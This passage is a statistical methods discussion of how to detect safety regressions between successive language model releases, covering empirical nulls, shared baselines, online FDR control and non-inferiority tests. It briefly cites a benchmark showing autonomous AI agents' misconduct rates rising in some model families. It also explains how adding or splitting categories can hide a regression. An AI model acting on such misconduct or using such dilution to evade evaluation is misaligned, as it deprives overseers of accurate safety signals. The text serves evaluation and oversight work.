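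If the estimator were applied to differences between models, with the average difference as the prediction and A equal to τ², a category of 20 prompts would keep only 6% of its deviation from the average, one of 400 would keep 55%, and one of 1,600 would keep 83%. These figures again assume a 5% unsafe rate and a τ of 1.7 points. The estimator treats the excess variance as real differences to keep, whereas the null model treats it as background to ignore, so a developer who uses both should explain why.

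Xia and colleagues argue against using shrunken estimates to decide which units to flag. Shrinkage lowers the average error by making estimates slightly more accurate for the many ordinary units, but it makes them much less accurate for the few extreme units that an inspector wants to find. Once another method has flagged a category, shrunken estimates are more useful for describing its probable change.

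Newer work on language models uses the same idea in fully Bayesian form. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the success rates of each domain's subdomains as draws from one beta distribution, which it estimates from the data. This also helps with rare failures. If the beta distribution has a mean of 5% and counts for as much as 40 prompts, a category with no failures in 20 prompts gets an estimated rate of 3.3% instead of zero. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends such partial pooling when sample sizes are uneven, which happens when an evaluation stops early on questions with consistent answers. Both methods estimate how well one model performs, so they would need to be extended to compare two versions.

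### Correlation between categories

Correlation can distort the null even when each z-score is valid on its own. Suppose 300 unchanged categories form ten groups of 30, and the z-scores in each group share a random component. The histogram will be wide if the ten components happen to lie far apart in a given evaluation, and narrow if they lie close together. These differences average out over many evaluations, but a developer has to estimate the null from just one.

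Efron derived an approximation for the size of this effect:

σ0² = 1 + √2·A

A is a random variable with one value for the whole data set. It has mean 0 and standard deviation α, which is also the standard deviation of the correlations over all pairs of cases. In the breast cancer data α was 0.153, about what ten independent groups would produce with a correlation of 0.50 within each. If A equals α, then σ0 is 1.10, and more than twice as many null z-scores fall below −3 as the theoretical null predicts. In the HIV gene data α was about 0.42, which is large enough that a moderately negative A could explain the narrow σ0 of 0.75.

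Efron simulated the effect of correlation with 3,000 z-scores, 300 of them non-null. The 2,700 null scores each followed the standard normal exactly, but were as correlated as the breast cancer data. Over 1,000 simulations, Benjamini–Hochberg with the theoretical null and a 10% target had an average false discovery proportion of 9.1%, which is below the target. The average was 3% in the 5% of simulations with the narrowest histograms and 29% in the 5% with the widest. An analyst who sees a wide histogram therefore has good reason to distrust the 10% figure, and an empirical null adjusts for the width.

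A null comparison, such as a rerun, doesn't give the value of A for the real comparison, because each comparison has its own. The rerun may have a narrow histogram when the real comparison has a wide one.

In safety evaluations, the most obvious source of correlation is overlap. If two categories of 200 prompts share 50 prompts, as phishing and identity theft might, their differences have a correlation of about 0.25. Translation is another source. A few large groups of correlated categories distort the null much more than many small groups, so the effect of translation depends on which categories it correlates. Suppose a developer tests 50 topics in six languages and counts each combination as a category. If the z-scores for one topic have a correlation of 0.5 across languages, α is only about 0.06 and σ0 stays within about 5% of 1. If the correlation of 0.5 is instead between topics in the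 same language, perhaps because one translator worked on all of them, α is about 0.2 and σ0 could easily be 0.85 or 1.1.

Large groups of correlated categories also shift the average z-score. In the second case, the average of all 300 z-scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with 0.06 if they were independent. An estimated δ0 of 0.3 might then come from one badly translated set of prompts rather than a judge's offset. Efron's gene data had no such shift, because standardising the measurements made the average correlation zero.

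Correlation also matters when a developer tests a whole group of related categories at once. In an example from Efron, 15 genes from one biological pathway had an average z-score of 0.84. Comparing that average with those of random sets of 15 genes gave a p-value of 0.002. But genes in a pathway tend to vary together, so their average is more variable than that of a random set. Permuting the patients, which preserves the correlations between genes, gave a p-value of 0.048. In a safety evaluation, the equivalent is to swap the two models' labels on a scenario in every language and category at once.

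Empirical nulls adjust for the width of the histogram, but they don't reduce duplicate findings. If a model gets worse on fraud in all six languages, the report will list six regressions, and readers should count them as one.

### How many categories are enough

Efron's examples have at least 200 cases, about the minimum that the locfdr package assumes, because estimates from fewer cases are less precise. The chance error in the maximum-likelihood estimate of σ0 is about 0.07 with 300 independent categories, 0.12 with 100 and 0.17 with 50. With 50 categories, an estimate of 1.3 is therefore compatible with a true value of 1, and correlation between categories makes the error larger.

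An analyst who trusts the theoretical null can manage with fewer. Yang, Li and Bickel (2018), in *Empirical Bayes estimation of posterior probabilities of enrichment*, compared fdr estimators for categories of genes, which typically number in the tens or hundreds. They consider Efron's methods less reliable at this scale. For about 100 categories they recommend fitting a mixture in which every non-null category has one of a few effect sizes. With about ten categories, that mixture has too many parameters, and they recommend a simpler rule. It sorts the p-values of the m categories from smallest to largest and estimates the fdr of the category with rank r as

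m × p_(2r) / (2r)

with a maximum of 1. Categories in the less significant half all get an fdr of 1. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg estimate of the tail-area rate, taken at twice the category's rank. It tends to overestimate the fdr.

Suppose a system card covers 16 policy areas and the two smallest p-values are 0.001 and 0.02. The estimated fdr of the first area is 16 × 0.02/2 = 0.16, which is below the 0.2 cutoff. If the second p-value were 0.04, the first area's estimated fdr would be 0.32, even though the evidence in that area is the same. For a single category, Yang and colleagues use a method that requires the analyst to guess p0.

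None of these small-scale methods can detect a null that is too wide. With 16 areas, or even 100, the developer has to get the standard errors right in advance or measure τ on separate controls with many more categories.

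## Repeating the comparison over successive model versions

Developers usually run the same safety categories on every release, so their results form a table with a row for each category and a column for each comparison. This table can help when an evaluation has too few categories to estimate a null. For example, 16 policy areas over 12 comparisons give 192 z-scores. But the columns are usually not independent, because neighbouring comparisons share data.

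### Shared baseline runs

Suppose a developer runs version A once and compares versions B and C with the stored results. If each version's measured rate in a category has an independent error with variance v, both differences have variance 2v. The error in A's rate contributes v to their covariance, so the two z-scores have a correlation of 0.5. If the developer instead compares each version with its predecessor, an error that increases B's measured rate raises B − A and lowers C − B, so the correlation is −0.5.

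In the constructed example, each category has 400 prompts and an unsafe rate near 5%, so one run's rate has a standard error of 1.09 points. If the baseline's rate in one category is two standard errors too low, at 2.8%, every later difference from that baseline is 2.2 points too high, which adds 1.4 to the z-score. Even if the theoretical null is otherwise correct, each unchanged version then has a 22% chance of looking significantly worse in that category, instead of 2.5%. About seven of 300 categories will have a baseline rate at least this far below the true rate. The same false alarms will tend to recur at each release, and a developer could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation. If each version is instead compared with the one before it, a single run with an unusually high unsafe rate looks like a regression followed by a recovery.

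Rerunning the baseline for every comparison removes the correlation that comes from randomness in its responses. Averaging m stored baseline runs reduces this correlation to 1/(m + 1), or 0.2 for four runs. Neither method removes consistent errors. For example, if the judge is lenient with A's style on fraud prompts, every later version will look worse on fraud.

Medical researchers have a similar problem in platform trials, which add new treatments over the years and compare them all with one control group. Robertson, Wason and colleagues (2022) simulated such trials in *Online error control for platform trials*, comparing each treatment only with control patients who joined while that treatment was in the trial. A fresh baseline run has the same advantage, because it cancels changes in the server or judge since the previous release.

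Fresh runs of the baseline matter even more when its failures determine which prompts go into the evaluation. According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI built its main benchmark of disallowed content around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Some such failures happen by chance, so if a developer stores them as the baseline result, later versions will look safer than they are.

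### Testing several versions at once

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, replaces separate comparisons of two models with a single model of all the scores. The score of version m on prompt j is

score = μ + α_m + δ_j + γ_jm

where μ is the overall average, α_m is the effect of the version, δ_j is the prompt's difficulty for every version, and γ_jm is the remaining error. The analyst first tests whether any of the α_m differ, using a repeated-measures analysis of variance. This omnibus test compares the variation between versions with the remaining error. Only if it is significant does the analyst compare pairs of versions, with a correction for the number of pairs. With two versions, the method reduces to the ordinary paired test.

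In a simulation with four equally good models and 400 shared questions, the six uncorrected pairwise tests gave at least one false positive 19.2% of the time. Six independent tests would have done so 26.5% of the time. The rate was lower here because the pairs share models, which makes their false positives tend to occur together. The omnibus test gave a false positive 5.2% of the time, and the Bonferroni-corrected tests gave at least one 4.2% of the time. On real data from six small open models, 5 of 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 did after.

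A safety developer could run the omnibus test in each category across all releases, but this would not fix a null that is too wide. For questions that come in clusters, such as subjects, Mandujano Reyes adds an effect for each cluster. This effect is the same for every model, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one model's score from another's. The method has no term for a model that does unusually well or badly in one cluster, which is the kind of variation that τ measures. On the real data, its standard error for a difference was 0.0130, almost the same as the 0.0128 from a paired test that ignores clusters. The omnibus test will also flag categories in which a judge misreads one version's style.

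### Pooling past comparisons

Some categories vary more than others from release to release. A hierarchical model can estimate each category's usual volatility by combining its own history with the average for all categories. Let z_it be the z-score of category i in past comparison t, δ_t the centre of the null in that comparison, and T the number of past comparisons. The estimated null variance for the category is

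σ_i² = [ν·σ0² + Σ (z_it − δ_t)²] / (ν + T)

where the sum runs over the past comparisons. Here ν is the number of comparisons that the average σ0² counts for. If the categories' histories differ no more than chance would explain, ν should be large, so that all categories have nearly the same null. When category sizes differ, 1 + τ²/s_i² should replace σ0².

Suppose σ0 is 1.5, ν is 10 and T is 6. A category whose z-scores have typically been 3 away from the centre gets a σ_i of 2.2, and one whose z-scores have typically been 0.7 away gets 1.3. If the new null is centred on 0.4, a z-score of 5 is 2.1 standard deviations from the centre in the first category and 3.6 in the second.

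Pooling also makes the estimate of σ0 more precise. Four independent comparisons of 300 categories would halve its chance error, from about 0.07 to 0.035. The benefit is smaller when comparisons share runs. A series of successive comparisons estimates one category's volatility about as precisely as two thirds as many independent ones. If all comparisons use one stored baseline run, that estimate can't be more precise than one from four independent comparisons, however many are pooled. The centre δ_t is less suitable for pooling because it depends on how the judge reacts to a particular version's style. Past values mainly show how large such offsets usually are.

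A developer with few past releases might use training checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 small models that differed only in random initialisation or data order. Benchmarks that varied more between these models also tended to vary more between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for initialisation and 0.86 for data order). Most of the benchmarks tested knowledge, mathematics or coding, but the result suggests that checkpoints could help to rank safety categories by volatility. They wouldn't show how much a new response style would change a judge's scores.

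Past releases must also be free of the effects the developer wants to find. Suppose one of the six earlier comparisons included a real regression with a z-score of 6, and the others were typical. The category's σ_i would rise from 1.5 to 2.0, or to 2.4 if the next release fixed the regression and produced an equally large fall. Categories that have regressed before would then be the hardest to flag again.

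Real changes between versions are common enough to matter. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The misconduct rate fell in five families and rose in four, including clear increases of 22.8 points for Grok and 14.9 points for GPT. Developers should therefore leave confirmed changes out of the pool.

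### Changes of judge, prompts or settings

Comparisons can be pooled only if the prompts, judge and settings stayed the same. OpenAI's system cards give three different scores for GPT-5.1 Instant on non-violent illicit behaviour. The share of acceptable responses was 0.853 in the November 2025 card, 0.656 in the March 2026 card for GPT-5.3 Instant, and 0.907 in the May card for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI warns that values for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those at launch. The 25-point gap between the March and May scores is too large to fit that description, so the prompts or the grading probably changed as well. Comparing GPT-5.1's score in the March card with GPT-5.5's in the May card would suggest an improvement of 30 points, while the May card alone shows one of 5 points.

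A simple rule is to keep a past comparison only if the current judge has labelled both models' responses to the current prompts. After changing the judge, the developer should rescore the stored responses, recompute the old z-scores, and drop any comparison whose responses were not stored. If no past comparisons remain, T is zero, and the developer has to estimate σ0 again from the current release.

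The judge can also change without notice. Kaplan points out that providers update models without renaming them, and cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. To detect such a change in a judge, a developer can rescore the same 1,000 stored responses at every release. If the judge normally changes 1.5% of its labels between runs, about 15 labels should change, and more than 27 would be a good reason to treat it as a new judge.

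### Gradual decline

In the constructed example, the null is centred on a rise of 0.6 points, which a judge's bias could explain. But suppose the rise is real and happens again at each of ten releases. The unsafe rate would more than double, from 5% to about 11%. The developer would still get a reassuring report every time, because a typical category would be exactly at the centre of the fitted null, with an fdr close to 1.

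Comparing each release with a fixed early version shows the decline. By the tenth release, the difference is about 6 points, with a standard error of 1.9 points per category. Adding up the ten differences between consecutive releases, each measured with fresh runs, would give the same total on average but with a standard error of about 6 points.

The fixed comparison also needs a limit on the total change, set in advance in percentage points. An empirical null is not enough because all the categories have risen together. Their z-scores against the early version would centre on about 3.2, and a null fitted to them would treat 3.2 as no change. With a limit of 2 points on the average rise, the developer would notice the problem at the fourth release. This limit is practical because the average over 300 independent categories has a standard error of about 0.15 points, but limits for single categories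 have to be wider.

If the total exceeds the limit, human labels can show whether the model or the judge is responsible. After a real improvement, the developer can also make the improved version the new reference, so that later releases can't lose the improvement unnoticed. The new reference needs a new run first, because the version with the best score probably also had some luck.

The GPT-5.5 Instant card gives a history of results in which a gradual decline could be missed. This table converts three of the card's eight rows to unsafe rates. An asterisk marks a significant change from the previous model by an exact paired McNemar test.

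| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.6% | 9.2% | 15.5% | 19.0% |
| Other sexual content | 6.8% | 6.0% | 14.3% | 19.4%* |
| Gore | 15.6% | 23.4% | 13.3% | 29.7%* |

The first category got worse at every release, by 11.4 points in total, but its last step was not significant and OpenAI describes the new model as comparable to its predecessor. The table doesn't give the number of prompts. By the unpaired formula, a 3.5-point step would be significant with about 900 prompts, and the total change with about 70, or 130 after Bonferroni correction for eight categories. Getting worse at every release is weak evidence by itself. If four versions were equally safe, each category would have a 1 in 24 chance of getting worse every time, so the chance that at least one of eight independent categories would do so is 29%. The prompts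 are also deliberately difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

OpenAI has sometimes compared a model with versions older than its immediate predecessor. In the web version of the GPT-5.3 Instant system card, OpenAI reported a regression in sexual content relative to both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1.

Comparing each version with the one before it is useful even when every version is also compared with a fixed one. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked how far the security of model-written code lagged behind its functionality. For three model families, this gap was smaller in the newest version than in the first but had widened in between. A comparison of only the first and last versions would have missed the widening.

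### Testing at every release

Testing 300 categories at each of ten releases means 3,000 tests. Applying Benjamini–Hochberg at the 10% level to each release separately doesn't keep the overall false discovery rate at 10%. If nothing ever changes, each release has a 10% chance of at least one false flag, and ten independent releases have a 65% chance. Because every flag is false when nothing changes, the overall false discovery rate is also 65%. The developer could instead rerun the procedure on all results to date, but *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) points out that this can keep changing past decisions, which would include some about models already in use.

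Online procedures avoid this by setting each threshold from past results only. The first was alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in *Alpha-Investing* (2008). It starts with a small budget of allowable error. A test at level α_t that yields no discovery reduces the budget by α_t/(1 − α_t), while a discovery adds a fixed amount. The method limits the average number of false discoveries as a share of the average number of all discoveries, which is a weaker guarantee than controlling the false discovery rate.

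Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, proved the stronger guarantee for a family of such rules when the p-values are independent. Their best-known rule is LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery". One version sets the threshold for test t at

α_t = w0·γ_t + b0·Σ γ_(t−ℓ)

where the sum runs over the positions ℓ of earlier discoveries. The γ values decrease and add up to 1, and w0 + b0 is at most the target rate. Each discovery therefore starts a new round of spending.

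The thresholds become very strict if no test yields a discovery. This example uses a 5% target, a starting budget of half that, and the γ values from Javanmard and Montanari's simulations. Without any earlier discoveries, the 300th test requires a two-sided z-score of about 4.7 and the 3,000th about 5.1, compared with 3.8 for a Bonferroni correction within one release.

Safety results arrive in batches, and using a whole batch at once recovers some power. Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, run Benjamini–Hochberg on each batch at a level that depends on earlier batches. If R_t is the number of flags in batch t, the levels α_t must satisfy

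Σ α_t × R_t⁺ / (R_t⁺ + flags in all other batches) ≤ α

where R_t⁺ is the largest number of flags that batch t could have if one of its p-values were zero, usually R_t + 1. Suppose α is 0.10 and the developer tests the first release at 0.05. If it has no flags, the second release can also use only 0.05. If it has nine, the second can use about 0.10, provided that R_t⁺ has its usual value.

These methods need valid p-values, as does DISCO, the e-value procedure described earlier. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas note that if null p-values fall below any threshold up to 1 + ε times as often as they should, the guaranteed bound on the error rate rises by the same factor. If σ0 is actually 1.5, an unchanged category passes a Bonferroni threshold for 300 tests about 70 times as often as the theoretical null implies. At LORD's threshold for the 300th test, the factor is nearly 600.

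The p-values must also remain valid given the past results that set their thresholds. Fisher (2021), in *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON*, shows that for well-powered tests this effectively means the p-values must be independent of those results. Positive dependence within a batch is acceptable, but reusing a stored baseline run makes p-values in different batches dependent. The practical harm may be small. In simulations by Robertson and colleagues with correlations of 0.5 and −0.5, an improved version of LORD still controlled the false discovery rate.

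Confirming alarms on fresh prompts often takes fewer responses. In the constructed example, Benjamini–Hochberg with the true null flags about 14 categories. Testing both models on 400 new prompts in each takes 11,200 responses, about 5% of the 240,000 in the full comparison. The fresh data are independent of the first test, including any unlucky baseline run, and the developer only has to correct for 14 tests. Writing new prompts takes work, so it helps to hold some back from the start.

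The confirmation should also use a different judge or human labels, because category-level errors caused by the original judge would recur on fresh prompts. In the constructed example, category-level errors account for more than half of the null variance. If the judge caused them and also scored the second test, an unchanged category with a first z-score of 4.3 would have an expected second z-score of about 2.6. A one-sided 5% test using the theoretical null would wrongly confirm a regression in that category about 77% of the time.

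## Broad regressions and missed harms

Retesting flagged categories on fresh prompts guards against false alarms, but it can't find a regression that the first test missed. An empirical null can hide even a large regression if the regression affects every category. Suppose the new model's unsafe response rate in the constructed example were a further three percentage points higher in all 300 categories. With s_i unchanged, every z-score would rise by 1.95, and so would the fitted δ0, from 0.4 to 2.35. Each category's fdr would stay the same, so the test would flag the same categories, even though the new model would give 3,600 more unsafe responses to the evaluation's 120,000 prompts.

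When we use the theoretical null, we test whether a category got worse. An empirical null subtracts δ0, so we instead test whether the category got worse by more than most others did.

### Unusual categories and absolute harm

For screening, the second question is often the right one. Efron had in mind researchers with thousands of cases who can follow up only a few, and a shift common to all the cases doesn't help them choose. *Simultaneous inference* (Efron, 2008) gives an example from brain imaging, a comparison of six children with dyslexia and six without at 15,443 locations in the brain. Benjamini–Hochberg with the theoretical null flagged 198 locations, most of them in one band. But the z-scores in that band were high across their whole range. Either the scanner was biased there or the two groups really differed throughout the band. Efron argues that in both cases the band's largest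 scores deserve no special attention. A null fitted to the band's 1,956 locations had a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.44, and with that null nothing was significant.

An empirical null also keeps the list of flagged cases short as an evaluation grows. Efron points out that if 99% of true effects are tiny and 1% are large, a test with the theoretical null eventually flags every case, while one with an empirical null keeps flagging only the 1% with large effects.

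The school data show the limits of this reasoning. Efron's z-scores subtract the typical gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students, 19.2 points, so a school with a 19-point gap looks ordinary. This makes sense for finding unusual schools, but it does not help an official whose job is to close the gap.

A developer is in much the same position as the official. Harmful advice does the same damage to the people who receive it whether or not the model also got worse at everything else. If all categories get equal use, a half-point rise in the unsafe response rate in each of 300 categories also produces far more unsafe responses than an eight-point rise in one.

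### Reporting the overall shift

A developer can answer both questions by reporting the overall shift in percentage points alongside the flags. If all categories have the same standard error s, the shift is δ0 × s, or 0.6 points in the constructed example. If categories differ in size, the shift is μ, the average offset in the model for unequal categories. The developer should also report the plain average of the differences, which includes the flagged categories and is 1.0 points in this example.

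The category scores alone can't show whether the shift is real. Their scatter gives it a standard error of about 0.15 points, so a shift of 0.6 looks decisive at four standard errors. But a judge that adds 0.6 points to every category leaves the scatter exactly as it was. The developer needs control comparisons to learn how large a shift can arise when nothing has changed. If K controls have average shifts with mean m and standard deviation ω, the test statistic for a new shift μ is

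t = (μ − m) / (ω × √(1 + 1/K))

with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose five pairs of models, each pair trained by one recipe with different seeds, show shifts of 0.1, −0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 points. Then m is 0.06, ω is 0.27, and a shift of 0.6 points gives a t of 1.8 and a two-sided p-value of 0.14, which is weak evidence. The 3.6-point shift in the opening example would give a t of 12.

Comparing models that differ only in their seed may not show how a judge reacts to a new style, so even a significant shift needs a check against human labels. If about 5% of responses are unsafe, labelling 2,000 responses from each model, sampled across all categories, gives a standard error of about 0.7 points for the difference in unsafe rates. That is small enough to confirm a 3.6-point shift but not a 0.6-point shift.

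### Many moderate regressions

A regression in a large minority of categories distorts the shape of the central peak as well as moving it. The table below is calculated from invented numbers. It assumes 300 categories, a theoretical null that is correct for the unchanged ones, and a true rise of two standard errors in each changed one. The fitted values come from central matching at the exact peak of the mixture density. The last two columns show how many real regressions have an fdr below 0.2.

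| Categories that got worse | True p0 | Fitted p0 | Fitted σ0 | Flagged, correct null | Flagged, fitted null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 6 | 5 |
| 60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 21 | 12 |
| 90 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.17 | 41 | 15 |
| 120 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 1.36 | 65 | 0 |

As more categories change, the fitted null absorbs more of the changes. With 120 regressions, the estimated fdr is at least 0.29 at every z-score, so the method flags no categories for the developer.

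The fitted p0 stays close to 0.9 in every row, so an analyst who checks Efron's condition that at least 90% of cases are null would find it roughly satisfied even when the true share is 60%. The fitted σ0 does rise, but a biased judge could also produce a value of 1.36. If controls give a σ0 near 1, the developer should investigate the extra width as a possible finding.

The fitted centre also understates the change. In the last row δ0 is 0.27, or 0.4 points at the standard error of the constructed example, while the plain average of the differences is 1.2 points. The plain average would therefore reveal this regression, but not a release in which 60 categories got worse and 60 improved by the same amount. To detect that, the developer would need human labels or a second judge in categories near the centre of the histogram.

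### How much the list misses

Even a correct null leaves some real regressions off the list. Efron measures how many with the average fdr among non-null cases. Nobody knows which cases those are, so the calculation weights each case by its probability of being non-null:

average non-null fdr = Σ fdr_i × (1 − fdr_i) / Σ (1 − fdr_i)

A value near 0.2 means a typical real effect will appear on a list made with the usual cutoff. In the constructed example, the value is 0.29 with the true null.

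In the prostate cancer data, the non-null genes had an estimated average local false discovery rate (fdr) of 0.68. About 422 of the 6,033 genes were expected to be non-null, but only 51 genes had an fdr below 0.2, and Efron estimated that 11% of the non-null genes passed that cutoff. If researchers repeated the whole study, Efron would expect a new list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the first. A list of safety regressions from a test with so little power would also change from run to run, and a developer might wrongly conclude that regressions missing from the latest list had gone away.

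Efron estimated that doubling the number of patients would have lowered the measure from 0.68 to 0.44. Doubling the number of prompts helps less when category-level errors are large. In the constructed example, it would reduce the total error in a category's difference by only 12%, compared with 29% if sampling were the only source of error.

The measure can also be too optimistic. In Efron's simulations, estimates with an empirical null averaged 0.23, while the true value was 0.32. The formula also takes its fdr values from the fitted null, so it barely counts regressions that the null has absorbed.

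### Showing that a category is no worse

A missing flag is only weak evidence that a category hasn't changed. To show that a change is small, the analyst needs an equivalence test. The analyst first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter, then runs two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the true difference is above +Δ and one against the hypothesis that it is below −Δ. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ, the analyst can call the difference negligible.

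*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied this test to scaffolds, which are programs that run a model through several steps instead of asking it once. Six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, the multi-agent scaffold adds a second copy of the model as a critic, and map-reduce splits the question into parts and combines the answers. Before collecting the data, Gringras registered a margin of 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision.

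The table shows the change in the unsafe rate compared with direct questions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks equivalence.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0.8* | 0.8* | 7.3 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.2* | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | −0.3* | −2.1 | −0.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.6* | −4.1 | 19.4 |
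| XSTest and OR-Bench (when to refuse) | 5.2 | 0.5* | −6.7 |

The pooled effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were each statistically significant yet equivalent to zero, because with this much data a test can detect a difference too small to matter. But pooling hid a rise of 5.2 points on the refusal benchmarks with ReAct and 7.6 points on BBQ with the multi-agent scaffold. Only 4 of the 12 separate comparisons were equivalent to zero. Averaging over models can also hide opposite changes. Map-reduce hardly changed the overall sycophancy score, but Claude Opus 4.6 got worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 improved by 18.8.

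The 7.3-point rise with map-reduce is another broad shift that may not reflect the models' behaviour. Splitting the question removed the multiple-choice options from most of the parts. When Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions, the change in format and the different scoring it required moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on four of the five benchmarks tested.

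An equivalence result means little without its margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points. McNemar tests found significant differences between the two languages for four models, but *NOLLI* called the results practically equivalent because no difference exceeded 4.8 points. That is reasonable for puzzles, but in a safety category with a 5% unsafe rate, a 10-point rise would triple the number of failures, and even a 2-point rise would add 40%. It also matters when the margin is chosen. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal activations, adopted a reviewer's margin of 7 points after the main results had been seen. All five intervals fell inside it, and the paper rightly labels the test exploratory.

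A developer usually cares only about increases in the unsafe rate, so one of the two tests is enough. This is a non-inferiority test, and it reverses the burden of proof. Let ε be the largest acceptable rise. A developer who releases a model unless harm is evident requires

d_i − 1.645 × s_i ≤ ε

while a non-inferiority test requires

d_i + 1.645 × s_i ≤ ε

Noisy data make the first rule easier to meet and the second harder. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated both rules on a model with 32 categories, one of which had worsened by slightly more than the 2-point tolerance. With 512 examples per category, the first rule released the model in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. Releasing a model because it has no fdr flags is a version of the first rule, and a wider null makes that rule more permissive.

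The first rule also became more lenient as categories were added, with its pass rate rising from 92.7% with one category to 99.7% with 32, because correcting for multiple tests makes harm harder to detect. The second rule needs no such correction because it requires every category to pass, so a model with one unacceptable category gets through only if that category's test wrongly passes it.

Non-inferiority tests have low power when data are limited. Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on real classifiers of handwritten digits, and it kept the old model every time because there was too little data to certify a new one. The same would happen with 300 safety categories. In the constructed example, an unchanged category would pass a 2-point non-inferiority test only 36% of the time, even if sampling were the only source of error. Each category would need about 5,500 prompts for all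 300 to have an 80% chance of passing together if none had changed. If the judge also added category-level errors of 1.7 points, no number of prompts would be enough. Non-inferiority tests are therefore more practical for the overall shift and for a dozen or so broad groups of categories. The fdr list can then suggest where narrower problems might be.

### Cutoffs based on costs

Efron's fdr cutoff of 0.2 reflects the cost of wasted research, which a safety developer may weigh differently. Let L_alarm be the cost of acting on a category that hasn't changed, and L_miss the cost of ignoring a real regression. Acting has an expected cost of fdr × L_alarm, and ignoring the category has an expected cost of (1 − fdr) × L_miss. Acting is cheaper when

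fdr < L_miss / (L_miss + L_alarm)

An fdr cutoff of 0.2 implies that a miss is a quarter as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is instead ten times as bad, the cutoff is 10/11, or 0.91. In the constructed example, a category with a z-score of 3 has an fdr of 0.89, so it is probably unchanged but still worth rerunning.

With the 0.91 cutoff, the developer would rerun every category with a z-score above about 2.9. The rerun would cover about 30 categories, including 16 or 17 of the 18 real regressions, and would take a tenth as many responses as the full comparison. The 0.2 cutoff would flag 11 categories and miss almost 8 regressions. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a miss as ten, the expected loss is 28 units with the 0.91 cutoff and 77 with the 0.2 cutoff.

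The consequences of an error depend on the action and the category. Rerunning a category takes little effort, but delaying a release is disruptive, so a developer can reasonably use a cutoff of 0.91 for rerunning and one closer to 0.2 for delaying. Missing a regression in help with weapons is also worse than missing one in rude language.

The estimate of p0 matters more when the fdr cutoff is high. An error of a few percent in p0 barely changes an fdr of 0.1, but it can easily move an fdr near 0.9 across the cutoff. In the constructed example, estimating the null by central matching would bias p0 and σ0 slightly upward, raising the fdr at z = 3 from 0.89 to 0.92, just above the cutoff. For actions that take little effort, such as reruns, it makes sense to include the borderline cases.

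The formula also treats an unchanged category as harmless. With an empirical null, "unchanged" means only that the category shifted along with the other categories, so a developer should decide separately how to respond to the overall shift.

### Changing the set of categories

A category's fdr depends on all the other categories, so a developer can hide a regression in one category without changing that category's prompts or responses. In the constructed example, adding 300 unchanged categories with the same null raises the fdr at a z-score of 5 from 0.12 to 0.23, so a category with that score is no longer flagged.

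Adding noisier categories hides a regression more effectively. Suppose the z-scores of the 300 new categories have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1.5, perhaps because the categories cover subjects that the judge handles badly. The fdr at a z-score of 5 then rises to 0.51. (A single normal null fitted to the combined peak would have a σ0 of 1.67 and give an fdr of 0.31, which is still above the cutoff.) Splitting a category can also hide a regression. If a developer divides a category of 400 prompts into four of 100, a z-score of 5 becomes four z-scores of about 2.5, none of them close to the cutoff.

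None of this requires bad intent. In the brain data, a combined analysis flagged nine locations in the back half of the brain, while separate analyses of the two halves flagged none in the back and 281 in the front. Efron gives a formula that connects the two kinds of analysis. For a class A of cases,

fdr_A(z) = fdr(z) × Pr(A | null, z) / Pr(A | z)

The fraction divides A's share of the null cases with score z by A's share of all cases with that score. In the example with noisy additions, the original categories make up 14% of the null categories with a z-score of 5, but 56% of all categories with that score. Multiplying 0.51 by 0.14/0.56 gives about 0.13, which matches the original 0.12 apart from rounding. An outside reviewer who has the z-scores and knows which categories are new can therefore undo much of the dilution, if they can estimate a null for each group.

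Fixing the rules in advance leaves less room for such choices. Before seeing any scores, the developer can record the categories and their prompts, the judge, the method for estimating the null, the cutoffs and the equivalence margins. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers that does some of this. The tool stores a fixed test set with a hash that reveals any later edit, and users set the threshold for a regression beforehand.

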